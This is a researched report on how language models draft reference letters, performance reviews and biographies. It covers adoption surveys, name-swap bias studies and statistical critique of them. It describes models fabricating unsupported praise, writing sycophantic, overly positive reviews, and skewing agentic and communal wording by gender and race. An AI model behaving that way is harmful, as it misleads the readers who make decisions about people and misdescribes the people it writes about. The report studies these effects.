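# AI-drafted biographies, evaluations and recommendations: harms, human review and disclosure

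## Which documents are at issue, and how do language models come to write them?

Reference letters, performance reviews, peer reviews of scientific papers, care records and biographies all describe a person, or a person's work, to someone who may act on the description. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many of the people who write these documents have drafted them with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The writer supplies a few facts, the program generates a draft, and the writer signs it, with or without corrections. This saves time, but it also means that some of the sentences on which a career or a course of treatment depends were not written by anyone who knew the person.

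These documents all involve the same roles. The *subject* is the person the document describes. The *signatory* signs it and is accountable for it. The *reviewer*, who is often also the signatory, checks the draft before anyone uses it. (To avoid confusion, this report calls someone who judges a scientific paper a *referee*.) The *reader* is the person or system that receives the finished document and uses it to make a decision.

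### From notes to prompt

The Atlantic's *The End of Recommendation Letters* opens at a faculty lunch, where one professor wonders whether AI could generate a reference letter for a student. Suppose the professor types one line into a chatbot: "recommendation letter for Anna Reyes, organic chemistry, A-minus, ran a lab section, applying for a master's degree". The chatbot returns a full page within seconds. The professor fixes the date, signs the letter and uploads it.

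Problems can begin before the model generates anything, because the professor's knowledge may be incomplete. Reyes may have rebuilt an experiment after the equipment failed, and the professor may never have heard about it or may have forgotten. Bosses also misremember and give too much weight to the recent past, as Peter Cappelli, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, points out in Carrier Management (2025). Benjamin Levick of the card company Ramp adds that a manager with only a few hours to write a review might read 2% of the material and base the whole review on it.

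The professor then types a prompt, the instruction for the model. It contains less than the professor knows, because typing is the chore the professor wanted to avoid. It can also include details that should stay private. In a survey of 399 managers by The Predictive Index, a company that sells workplace assessments, 44% said they had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools, according to CIO Dive. A name can also affect the draft. "Anna Reyes" suggests a woman, perhaps Hispanic, and every sentence the model writes can depend on that.

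### How the model fills the page

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole draft is a long product:

P(draft | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

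Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are successive tokens, and the bar means "given". Developers shape these probabilities by training the model on a very large body of human writing. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which favours complete, polished and agreeable text. Nothing in the product compares a sentence with Anna Reyes's record. Some systems first search the web or a company's files and add the results to the prompt, and some work through a request at length or ask for missing details before they answer. These steps give the model more text to work from, but it still produces the draft one token at a time, each conditioned on the text already there.

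The professor's prompt has 17 words. The 1,707 human-written letters analysed in *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* (Feldman, Papageorge and colleagues, 2023) averaged 498 words. To write a letter of that length, a chatbot would add about 480 words to what the professor supplied, based on what such letters usually contain.

Much of this filling is harmless, like the greeting or the offer to answer further questions. But the draft might also include "her lab reports were consistently among the best in the class". That is a *fabricated statement* (commonly called a "hallucination"), a claim that nothing in the supplied facts supports. "She is a joy to teach" belongs instead to the *evaluative framing*, the part of a text that judges the subject rather than reporting facts. A transcript might contradict the claim about lab reports, but no document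 will contradict the claim that she is a joy to teach.

Framing can also be slanted. *Agentic language* presents someone as leading, deciding and achieving, as in Reyes "took charge of a lab section". *Communal language* presents someone as warm, helpful and cooperative, as in Reyes "supported her classmates in the lab". Both phrases fit the note in the prompt, but they leave different impressions. A *doubt-raiser* is a phrase that weakens praise, such as "she can do the job". When such wording differs by group, such as gender or race, even though the facts are the same, the result is a *skewed description*. Researchers look for this with a *name-swap test*, in which they generate the same document twice, changing only the name or the pronouns, and compare the results.

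### Review, signature, reader, file

People tend to read fluent text less carefully. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere, and a busy signatory has good reason to give in to it. Although the professor looked at the letter and fixed the date, it was still an *unreviewed draft*, meaning generated text that someone uses without anyone checking it against what they know of the subject. TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI* reports a survey of 1,000 US professionals by ZeroBounce, an email-services company. It found that 35% of employees had relied on AI to help draft or edit sensitive texts, and that some had pasted the output in without changes.

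By signing the letter, the professor presents the model's guesses as their own testimony. Readers give weight to a reference because a named person who knew the subject vouches for it, but the professor did not think of these sentences and may not believe them. The first reader of a performance review is usually the employee it describes. Cappelli expects employees who know that AI was involved to discount even praise: "Does the boss really think that?" An admissions committee has more trouble knowing what to discount, because it receives 500 fluent words and cannot tell which 17 came from the professor.

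After the decision, the document goes into a file, where any fabricated statement in it becomes part of a signed record. A later manager, clinician or biographer may copy that statement, and so may a language model whose software draws on stored records.

### Misdescription and lost opportunity

These documents can harm a person in two ways, which need different evidence. Misdescription is a false or skewed account of a person, which wrongs that person whatever the reader does next. Lost opportunity is the job, place or service that a reader withholds because of the account. The letter might understate what Reyes achieved, and she might still get her place on her grades. Or the letter might be accurate, and the committee might turn her down because it suspected a chatbot had written it and ignored the praise. In a care record, a sentence that understates how much help a patient needs is a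 misdescription as soon as someone files it, but it leads to a lost service only if an assessor then grants fewer hours.

Researchers can show that documents misdescribe people by comparing the texts with each other or with the facts. To show that people lose opportunities as a result, they need a different kind of experiment, one that tests whether the wording changes readers' decisions. People who argue about AI-drafted documents often mistake proof of skewed wording for proof of lost jobs.

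An AI draft can also misdescribe someone by flattering them. Carrier Management warns that because chatbots tend toward sycophancy, an AI-assisted review may be too positive and fail to address real problems in someone's work. The employee then doesn't learn what to fix, and a colleague with a franker manager looks worse by comparison.

### What human writers do

Letters that professors write without a chatbot are not necessarily neutral. *Exploring the Color of Glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003) studied letters for successful applicants to faculty posts at a large American medical school and found more doubt-raisers in the letters for women. According to a summary of the study in *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* (Lin, Oh and colleagues, 2019), the letters for women also had more "grindstone" adjectives, such as "committed"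 and "tireless", and fewer words for ability and talent, such as "analytical" and "genius". *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) found that writers described women in more communal terms. Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007) found fewer standout words, such as "superb", in letters for women applying for chemistry and biochemistry posts. A later systematic review of letters in academic medicine, by Khan and colleagues, also found more communal language and more doubt-raisers in letters for women.

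Other papers report much weaker results than their titles suggest. Lin and colleagues used a program to count words in nearly 90 categories across 1,318 letters for 440 applicants to an eye-surgery residency. The men and women had similar exam scores, grades and activities. The researchers tested each category for a gender difference and found four that were significant. Letters for men scored higher on "authentic" and "leisure" language, and letters for women scored higher on "feel" and "biological processes" words. At the usual 5% threshold, 90 tests would produce four or five such results by chance alone. The differences are also tiny, and the gap in "authentic" language is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The findings are about as consistent with no bias as with bias, though Lin and colleagues read them as consistent with earlier work on bias.

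Feldman and colleagues found mixed evidence of gender differences in surgery letters. Writers used words such as "compassion", "sympathetic" and "passive" more often for women, and mentioned husbands more. They also used more terms of leadership, mastery and ability for women, and more terms of humility, professionalism and integrity for men. Overall counts of agentic and communal terms did not differ significantly between men and women applicants, whatever the writer's sex. The reported average lengths, 518 words for men's letters and 492 for women's, are inconsistent with the stated overall average of 498. Because there were three times as many letters for men, that average is possible only if the labels are swapped and women had the longer letters. Feldman and colleagues also cite reviews of applications in paediatric surgery and complex general surgical oncology that found no meaningful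 gender difference. They speculate that the larger share of women in those fields may protect against bias.

Real letters in an archive describe different people, and counting words cannot correct for those differences. In the surgery sample, the men had higher exam scores than the women (the 61st percentile on average, against the 51st), so some differences in wording may reflect differences in the applicants. Lin and colleagues chose not to compare letters by minority status because the scores differed too much. Skew in the strict sense requires identical facts, which a name-swap test can guarantee for generated text but an archive cannot.

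Some older studies of human-written letters found a clear bias against women, while studies in some specialties found little or none. To be judged fairly, generated letters should be compared with those human letters, not with an ideal. Even where the average bias is equal, generated letters have one disadvantage, which is that they lack the variation between human writers. Among the surgeons, men wrote more about integrity and humility when the applicant was a man, and women writers showed no such gap, though they wrote only 175 of the letters. When thousands of signatories draft with the same model, they share any bias it has, and an applicant with three referees may be affected by it three times.

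### How many people draft this way

Large employers have begun to build AI drafting into their own software. JPMorgan Chase lets supervisors use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews. According to Carrier Management, the bank's guidelines call the technology "not a substitute for human judgment" and forbid managers to use AI to assign performance scores or to make pay or promotion decisions. The bank tells staff to treat the output as a "starting point" and holds them responsible for what they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*. Even under these rules, a draft may influence the score if the manager reads it before settling on one.

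Citigroup has automated an earlier stage, the gathering of information. In October 2025 it launched Citi Performance Assist, which collects information about an employee from the bank's systems and drafts the manager's evaluation, HR Dive reports. Employees can also draft their self-evaluations with AI. Using these records leaves the model less to invent than a one-line prompt does, but the tool also selects which facts count, and the manager first sees the employee's year summarized in a finished text. Citi says managers remain fully responsible for the result. Employees can opt out, and fewer than 1% have, which the bank's head of total rewards takes as a sign that they are comfortable with the tool. This is weak evidence, because employees who opt out are telling the person who rates them how to do the rating. Jane Fraser, the chief executive, presented the tool as a relief from one of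 the "greatly dreaded annual processes", according to Financial Planning's *Citi looks to AI to help bosses write performance reviews*.

IBM has a similar system. Its head of human resources told the industry analyst Josh Bersin that an AI agent helps write performance reviews, according to *Yes, HR Organizations Will (Partially) Be Replaced by AI, And That's Good* (Bersin, 2025). Bersin is enthusiastic about AI and sells an AI product for human resources. Such tools appeal to employers because they save time. Boston Consulting Group puts the saving in writing time at up to 40%, according to Raconteur. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told HR Dive that managers more commonly use AI as "an ignorant ghost-writer assistant", giving it basic prompts, and that the results sound authoritative but lack the detail an employee could act on.

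The most recent survey of managers in general comes from the company Headway. Of the 1,000 managers it asked, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026). TechRadar compares this with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier, probably ZeroBounce's. The drop may not reflect a decline in use, since the two companies asked different people different questions.

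Resume Builder, a site for job seekers, commissioned a survey of 1,342 US managers in June 2025. About six in ten used AI for decisions about their staff. Of these, 88% used it to draft performance improvement plans, 91% to assess performance and 64% to help decide on dismissals, and more than a fifth of them often or always let it make decisions without human input. The questions do not separate drafting from deciding, however. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) notes that a manager who "uses AI" for layoffs might be organising data for reviews or might be asking ChatGPT whom to lay off.

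Organisations with no drafting software to sell report lower figures. Gallup surveyed 22,368 employed adults in late 2025, and 55% of managers said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. Resume Builder's figure some months earlier was 65%, which suggests its sample leaned toward keen users. The closest thing to an independent figure for performance reviews comes from SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, though it sells training in AI. SHRM found that about 13% of organisations use AI in their review process, and informal use may be higher, according to Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The 13% counts organisations, so it would not include a manager who opens a public chatbot without asking anyone. In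 its 2026 report on AI in human resources, SHRM found that 39% of 1,908 professionals surveyed in December 2025 had AI somewhere in their human resources function, most often in recruiting.

The education research organisation foundry10 found in 2024 that about a third of US high school teachers had used AI to help write recommendation letters, according to Government Technology's *A Teacher's Use Case for AI*. Riddhi Divanji, a co-author, acknowledged in EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) that the share had most likely risen since. The figures for university teachers cover only general use. In *The AI Challenge*, Watson and Rainie (2026) surveyed a non-scientific sample of 1,057 US faculty in November 2025 and found that 31% used generative AI at least daily and 26% never did. In nursing, a report from the information company Wolters Kluwer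 Health found that 46% of US nurses use generative AI in their roles, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but this figure is not specific to writing patient records.

Such self-reports reveal little about how much AI is used in peer review. In a 2024 study by Ng and colleagues, 67% of researchers said they had never used a chatbot to critique other people's work, while other surveys suggest wide use of AI across academic writing. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* argues that the estimates differ because people often do not disclose that they used AI, and because neither software nor human judges can reliably identify reviews written by a model.

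## How is a skewed description measured, and what did the first studies find?

To find out whether AI drafts treat people alike, researchers need name-swap tests on many documents and a way to score each document numerically. Surveys of AI use cannot show this.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the short bias tests that developers already run on their models predict bias in longer writing. In one such test, a model reads a sentence about a physician and a secretary and has to decide which of them "she" refers to. The study scored seven models on three short tests and on three writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. A developer who used the short tests to pick a model would have found the one least biased in the writing tasks no more often than by picking at random. Results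 on one writing task mostly failed to predict results on the others, too. Researchers who want to measure bias in reference letters therefore have to generate and study such letters, and their findings may not hold for care records.

### Letters for Kelly and Joseph

Lum and colleagues considered a study of reference letters to be the earlier work closest to realistic use. In that study, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Alpaca, a smaller open model, with two kinds of prompt. A minimal prompt gave only a name, gender, age and occupation, for example "Kelly, a 20 year old female student". A longer prompt added a biography.

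For the minimal prompts, they combined two names (Kelly and Joseph), five ages and 12 occupations, and had ChatGPT write one letter for each of the 120 combinations. They compared the wording with an odds ratio. Suppose the men's letters contain 1,000 adjectives, of which 30 are "confident", and the women's letters contain 1,000 adjectives, of which 15 are "confident". The odds of meeting "confident" are then 30 to 970 for men and 15 to 985 for women:

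odds ratio = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (15 ÷ 985) ≈ 2.03

A ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of the men's letters, and a ratio below 1 means it is more typical of the women's. Most single words occur too rarely in 120 letters to give a stable ratio, so Wan and colleagues pooled the words into nine lists. The ratio was 1.25 for masculine words, 1.18 for agentic words, and between 1.06 and 1.08 for words of ability, leadership and outstanding quality. It was 1.00 for professional words, 0.91 for communal words, 0.85 for feminine words and 0.84 for personal words.

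Eight of the nine ratios are in the stereotyped direction, but most are close to 1, and none has a confidence interval. The word lists also overlap (for instance, "lead" counts as both a leadership word and a masculine word), so these are not nine separate findings. Because the test uses only one name for each gender, it cannot separate the effect of gender from that of other differences between "Kelly" and "Joseph".

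The longer prompts were closer to normal use. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia, mostly of performers, writers and other public figures. They picked two paragraphs from each, inserted a random man's or woman's name and changed the pronouns to match. This gave them 3,014 biographies for each gender. ChatGPT produced a usable letter every time. Alpaca failed on about 30% of the prompts, sometimes by repeating a single word, which left 4,228 letters.

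The word counts from these letters are hard to interpret. The adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning". The ten most typical of its letters for men included "respectful" and "reputable", but also "humble", "generous" and "kind", which are not especially agentic. The nouns typical of the letters for women included "beauty" and "delight", but also "trailblazer" and "icon".

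The analysis of style gave clearer results. Wan and colleagues ran each sentence through three classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to label it as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. They then calculated the percentage of formal, positive and agentic sentences in each letter and compared men with women using a t statistic:

t = (M − W) ÷ √(s_M² ÷ n_M + s_W² ÷ n_W)

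M and W are the average percentages for men and women, s is the standard deviation within each group, and n is the number of letters. The top line is the gap between the groups, and the bottom line estimates how far that gap would vary by chance. A large t therefore points to a real difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least that large if the model treated men and women alike, so a small p-value is evidence of skew. (The paper states at one point that a small value of the t statistic itself indicates bias, which is a slip.)

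Both models used more agentic language for men. The t value was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻¹⁷. ChatGPT was also more positive about men (t = 5.93), and Alpaca was more formal about them (t = 3.04). The remaining two differences, in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity, had p-values of 0.07. Wan and colleagues counted these as significant because their threshold was 10%, but neither would be significant at the usual 5%.

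Because t grows with the number of letters, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value. With 3,014 letters on each side, a t of 10.47 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. A gap of that size can still be visible in a single pair of letters. Given the same biography of someone in the food business, ChatGPT praised the woman's kindness and willingness to help, and predicted that the man's experience would let him thrive in any kitchen. But Wan and colleagues chose that pair by hand, and most pairs would look more alike.

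### Are the fabricated parts more skewed?

Wan and colleagues also asked whether the skew is worse in the parts of a letter that the model makes up. To find those parts, they checked each letter against the biography in the prompt:

1. They split the letter into sentences.
2. They paired each sentence with the whole biography.
3. They gave each pair to a second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another.
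4. They marked every sentence that did not follow from the biography as fabricated.

In Anna Reyes's letter, this check would pass "Anna earned an A-minus in organic chemistry" and rightly flag "her lab reports were consistently among the best in the class". It would also flag "she is a joy to teach", because no list of grades and duties implies that. The check therefore flags a good deal of evaluative framing along with the false facts.

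One of ChatGPT's sample letters mixes invention with real information. It recommends an actress under the invented name Kiril Renner, and the writer recalls first meeting her when she was 19 and starring in a film by François Truffaut. The film is real and starred Isabelle Adjani, but ChatGPT made up the meeting. The letter also shows a weakness of the method, since a model may identify the real subject from her films, whatever name the prompt gives.

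Next, Wan and colleagues compared the fabricated sentences with the full letters. In ChatGPT's letters for men, the fabricated parts were more formal and more positive than the full letters. In its letters for women, the fabricated parts were less agentic. Wan and colleagues concluded that the models amplify gender bias when they fabricate.

The p-values do not support that conclusion. The tests were one-sided, checking whether the fabricated parts scored higher than the full letter for men and lower for women. A p-value near 1.00 therefore means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. The tests of formality and positivity in ChatGPT's letters for women both gave 1.00, so the fabricated parts were more formal and more positive for women as well. The test of agency for men also gave 1.00, so the fabricated parts were less agentic for men too. By the same reading, Alpaca's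 fabricated parts were less formal, more positive and less agentic for both genders.

A likely reason is that sentences with no basis in a biography tend to be general praise, which is warm and says little about what anyone did. Fabrication might still widen the gap between men and women if the shift were larger for one gender. Testing this would require comparing the gap in the fabricated sentences with the gap in the full letters, which Wan and colleagues do not report.

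### Two hundred names and six prompts

Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used 100 men's and 100 women's names rather than a single pair. They took the names from a list of the most popular in the United States over the past century, and gave ChatGPT no other information about the person. They also preregistered the work, filing their predictions publicly before testing them, so they could not later present a surprise as something they had expected.

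Their research assistants used the ordinary ChatGPT website in May and June 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. For each letter, they opened a private browser window, logged in, requested the letter and closed the browser, so that no letter could influence the next. They generated 1,200 letters by using six prompts for each of the 200 names, then another 200, half for "Mary" and half for "James", for a total of 1,400.

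The researchers scored the letters with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what share of a text's words belongs to each of its dictionaries. They chose 22 of its measures and built six more from earlier research on letters written by people, including lists of agentic and communal words. They predicted no gender differences for a plain request about a research position. For an early career award and a "kind colleague" award, they predicted more agentic language for men and more communal language for women. Three longer prompts had the same purposes but more specific wording.

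The results for agentic and communal words, after a correction for the large number of tests, were:

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Research position in Colorado | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Early career award | More for men | No significant difference |
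| Career achievement award for a biological scientist | More for women | More for women |
| Kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |

Where the use of communal language differed by gender, it fit the stereotype. Agentic language didn't fit it consistently, since men got more of it on two prompts and women got more on two others. The longer prompt about a compassionate colleague produced significant differences on 24 of 28 measures, but only 10 of those differences were in the predicted direction. On that prompt, letters for women's names also used more achievement words and more of the words that guides for letter writers recommend.

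The prediction of no differences for the plain research position also failed. The agentic and communal lists showed no gender difference, but 13 of the other measures did, far more than the one or two expected by chance. ChatGPT clearly wrote differently for men's and women's names, but a small change in the request could reverse the direction of the differences.

A different choice of names could also reverse the result. With the early career award prompt, letters for women's names as a group contained fewer agentic words than letters for men's names. But in the 200 letters for Mary and James, which used the same prompt, Mary's contained more agentic words than James's, and more communal words too. A study of only these two names would have reached the opposite conclusion about agentic language, which is a good reason to be cautious about the Kelly and Joseph results.

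The most frequently recurring effects were ones few readers would notice. On five of the six prompts, letters for women scored higher on "social referents" (words that refer to people, such as "friend") and on "clout", a measure of how authoritative the writing sounds. On four, they contained more personal pronouns. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the higher clout score reflects a paternalistic tone towards women. The differences could also come from pronoun use alone, because LIWC counts "he" and "she" as social referents and its clout formula adds points for social words. A letter that used "she" where another repeated the applicant's name would score higher on all three measures, even if the content were otherwise identical.

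Kaplan and colleagues also planned to compare the letters' emotional tone but had to drop the comparison because nearly every letter scored at the top of the scale. They concluded that GPT-3.5 reproduced stereotypes about women more reliably than those about men. That fits the table better than a claim that the model generally presents men as leaders and women as helpers.

### Adding race

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) tested race, which neither of the two studies above did. It used a benchmark, a standard set of prompts and scores, called the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE). LABE has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt gives the subject's name and explicitly states their race and gender. The names cover men and women in four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Wan and Chang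 tested a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two small open models that people can run on their own computers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

They also built a better classifier for agentic language. They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in agentic and communal versions, asked two people to check the labels, and trained a model on the resulting 3,724 sentences. It correctly labeled 91.69% of the sentences held back from training. The classifier from the Kelly and Joseph study correctly labeled 66.49% of the same sentences, and guessing would get about half right. Random errors tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so the weak classifier does not by itself undermine the 2023 finding on agency.

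The new classifier has limits too, because it must label every sentence either agentic or communal, even "she is 30 years old", which is neither. Its accuracy was also measured on sentences that ChatGPT had made more agentic or more communal, and ordinary sentences in letters are probably harder to classify.

LABE's score for a group is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. In ChatGPT's letters for men, 57.9% of sentences were agentic and 42.1% communal, for a score of 15.8. In its letters for women, 53.3% were agentic and 46.7% communal, for a score of 6.5. Wan and Chang measure bias as the variance of the scores across groups. For two groups, the variance is half the squared difference between their scores, which here is about 43.5.

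That number can sound alarming, but it stands for a gap of less than five percentage points in the share of agentic sentences, or about one sentence in a letter of 20. Squaring also exaggerates contrasts between models, because a gap twice as wide gives a variance four times as large. And the variance leaves out which group came off worse, so the scores themselves are more informative. For reference letters they were:

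| Subject | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19.8 | 9.1 | 25.8 |
| White women | 10.2 | −2.9 | 16.6 |
| Black men | 13.5 | −0.8 | 13.0 |
| Black women | 4.7 | −5.3 | 5.5 |
| Hispanic men | 15.3 | 8.7 | 21.1 |
| Hispanic women | 6.0 | −7.3 | 7.7 |
| Asian men | 14.9 | 7.9 | 21.5 |
| Asian women | 5.2 | −3.0 | 13.9 |

The gender gap is the most consistent result in the benchmark. Men scored higher than women of the same race in all 36 comparisons, covering every model and type of document. Wan and Chang report no significance tests for these gaps, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Adding a fairness instruction to the prompts did not reliably close the gaps.

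Race had a less consistent effect. In reference letters from all three models, White subjects had the highest average score and Black subjects the lowest. The gap between these two groups in the share of agentic sentences was about three percentage points for ChatGPT and Mistral and six for Llama 3. The order sometimes differed in the other documents. In ChatGPT's biographies, for example, Asian subjects scored higher than White subjects.

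Wan and Chang report that the combination of race and gender produced the most bias. Averaged over the three types of document, each model's variance across all eight groups was higher than its variance by gender or race alone. This is partly a result of the measure itself, because the eight groups differ in both gender and race. In reference letters, however, the variance by gender alone was higher than the variance across all eight groups for ChatGPT and Mistral.

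In ChatGPT's letters, Black women had the lowest score, but it was no lower than the separate gaps for race and gender would predict. The gap between men and women was 8.8 points for Black subjects and 9.5 for White subjects. In Mistral's letters, the gender gap was smallest for Black subjects and largest for Hispanic ones.

The paper's title also simplifies the results. Across the nine combinations of model and document, Black women had the lowest score in five and Hispanic women in the other four. White men had the highest score in five, Asian men in three and Hispanic men in one. The widest spread was in Llama 3's reviews of professors, where Asian men scored −5.2 and Black women −40.1.

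### Are models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang conclude that model-generated text shows more gender bias than human writing. They scored three sets of texts that they label human and compared them with the models' output. The figures below are the men's score minus the women's, so a higher number means a larger gap in favour of men:

| Document | Texts labelled human | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
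|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

For reference letters, the comparison cannot support the claim, because models wrote both sets of letters. Wan and Chang could not find a large public collection of real letters, so they used letters from the 2023 study, which models had generated from the renamed Wikipedia biographies. They explain this in the text but still list those letters as human in their results.

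The biographies do come from people, but the paper's own figures for them contradict the claim. The gap was wider in the human texts than in those by ChatGPT and Llama 3, and only Mistral's texts had a slightly wider one. This comparison is also rough, because the human biographies cover 28 professions, including surgeons, pastors and software engineers, while the models wrote about 12 occupations, most of them in the arts and entertainment. As with archived letters, part of the human gap may also reflect real differences between the subjects.

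Professor reviews were the only case where all three models showed a clearly wider gap than human writers did. The human reviews came from RateMyProfessors, a website where students rate their teachers, and included 2,069 reviews of men but only 447 of women. The overall gap was small, but some departments had large gaps in opposite directions. Men scored 44 points higher in accounting, and women scored 21 points higher in fine arts. These figures are unstable because some departments had 20 or fewer reviews of women.

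The two kinds of review also differ greatly as texts, with the classifier labelling about 78% of sentences in the students' reviews as agentic, compared with 33% to 44% in the models' reviews. Students may use more agentic language, or the classifier, which was trained on biographies, may mislabel the complaints about exams and grading that are common on such websites. The result for reviews is suggestive, but a fair test would need people and models to write about the same professors from the same facts.

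### Do sparse prompts exaggerate the skew?

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that contain almost no information about the person described. Such prompts probably produce more skew than fuller ones, because gender is one of the few details from which the model can infer what is typical. When the prompt includes a detailed record, many of the model's sentences will restate facts that are the same whichever name is used.

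The mislabelled letters in LABE provide some evidence on whether giving the model more facts narrows the gap between men and women. The gap was 4.6 points when the prompt included a biography, compared with 9.3 to 10.8 points for the sparse prompts. Taken at face value, the biography cut the gap by half or more. But the subjects, the wording of the prompts and some of the models also differed, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much the extra facts helped. A gap remained even with the biography.

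Naming race and gender in the prompt may add to the skew. When asked to review Carmen, "a Hispanic female professor" of accounting, ChatGPT wrote that as a Hispanic female professor she brought a unique perspective to the classroom. Wan and Chang's software selected that sentence for a more agentic rewrite, so the classifier evidently counted it as communal. A prompt without those labels would be less likely to produce the sentence, and a model would probably not write the equivalent about a White man.

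How much this matters depends on how people draft. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those involved editing, criticising or summarising existing text, according to a summary from Harvard. People who work this way give the chatbot far more material than the sparse prompts did, so the tests may overstate the skew in their documents.

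These figures cover all kinds of writing, though, and letters and reviews may differ. If managers mostly give the model basic prompts, as Betsy Summers observed, they are doing much the same as the researchers did with Kelly and Joseph. The sparse tests are realistic enough for such users, except that few people would state the subject's race and gender.

All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with 30 pairs of prompts that described how the writer knew the applicant. They found no significant gender difference in agentic or communal words. Both the model and the prompts had changed from the earlier studies, so either could explain the result.

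## Do newer models still describe people differently?

Mao and colleagues' study of GPT-5 comes closest to answering this question for reference letters. They found no gap between men and women in agentic or communal language. They still concluded that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" differences between men and women, but the published numbers do not show that the differences are systematic.

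### Hannah, Eric and Alex

On 7 October 2025, Mao and colleagues had ChatGPT write letters from 30 descriptions of an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery. Each description had two versions, one calling the applicant Hannah and the other Eric, with matching pronouns. The researchers switched off ChatGPT's memory and deleted each chat before starting the next. About two weeks later they reran the 30 pairs, calling every applicant Alex so that only the pronouns differed within each pair. They scored the letters on 30 measures with LIWC, the word-counting program Kaplan and colleagues had used on GPT-3.5, and included Kaplan's lists of agentic and communal words.

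Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's (p = 0.761). Communal words made up 0.88% of his and 0.86% of hers (p = 0.856). The letters averaged about 307 words, so a typical one had six or seven agentic words and two or three communal ones, whether it described Eric or Hannah.

Four other differences reached the usual 5% threshold, three of them in the letters for Hannah and Eric and one in the letters for Alex. The percentages below are shares of all words:

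| Measure | Hannah | Eric | p | Alex (she) | Alex (he) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.67% | 4.17% | 0.045 | 4.32% | 4.35% | 0.899 |
| Communication words | 0.80% | 0.59% | 0.047 | 0.70% | 0.71% | 0.929 |
| Personal pronouns | 10.48% | 9.82% | 0.005 | 9.86% | 9.84% | 0.917 |
| Prosocial words | 2.81% | 2.83% | 0.917 | 3.27% | 2.79% | 0.003 |

Each of the four gaps was significant in only one run and almost vanished in the other, as chance findings usually do. Mao and colleagues suggest that a gendered name plus pronouns gives the model a stronger signal than pronouns alone. That could explain why three gaps disappeared with Alex, but not why the gap in prosocial words (such as "dependable" and "loyal") appeared only when the signal was weaker.

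Chance alone would produce about this many findings. Thirty measures in two runs make 60 tests, so at a threshold of 0.05 a model that treated men and women identically would yield about 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives. If the tests were independent, the probability of four or more would be

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(60, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁶⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.35

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of 60. The word lists overlap, so the tests are not fully independent and the 35% is only approximate. The expected three false positives do not depend on independence.

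Researchers who run many tests normally lower the significance threshold, but the paper reports no such correction. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This gives 0.05 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.05 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.0017 if each run counts separately. The smallest p-value in the study is 0.003, so none of the four differences would be significant at either threshold.

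Mao and colleagues also suggest that the extra auxiliary verbs in Hannah's letters may be a sign of hedging or doubt-raisers, but the other measures don't support this. LIWC's list of auxiliary verbs includes neutral words such as "did" and "is". It has a separate list of tentative words, such as "may" and "might", and Eric's letters scored slightly higher on that list (0.93% against 0.87%, p = 0.663).

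The extra personal pronouns are more likely to be a real difference, because Kaplan and colleagues also found them on four of their six prompts. But the gap is only two or three pronouns per letter.

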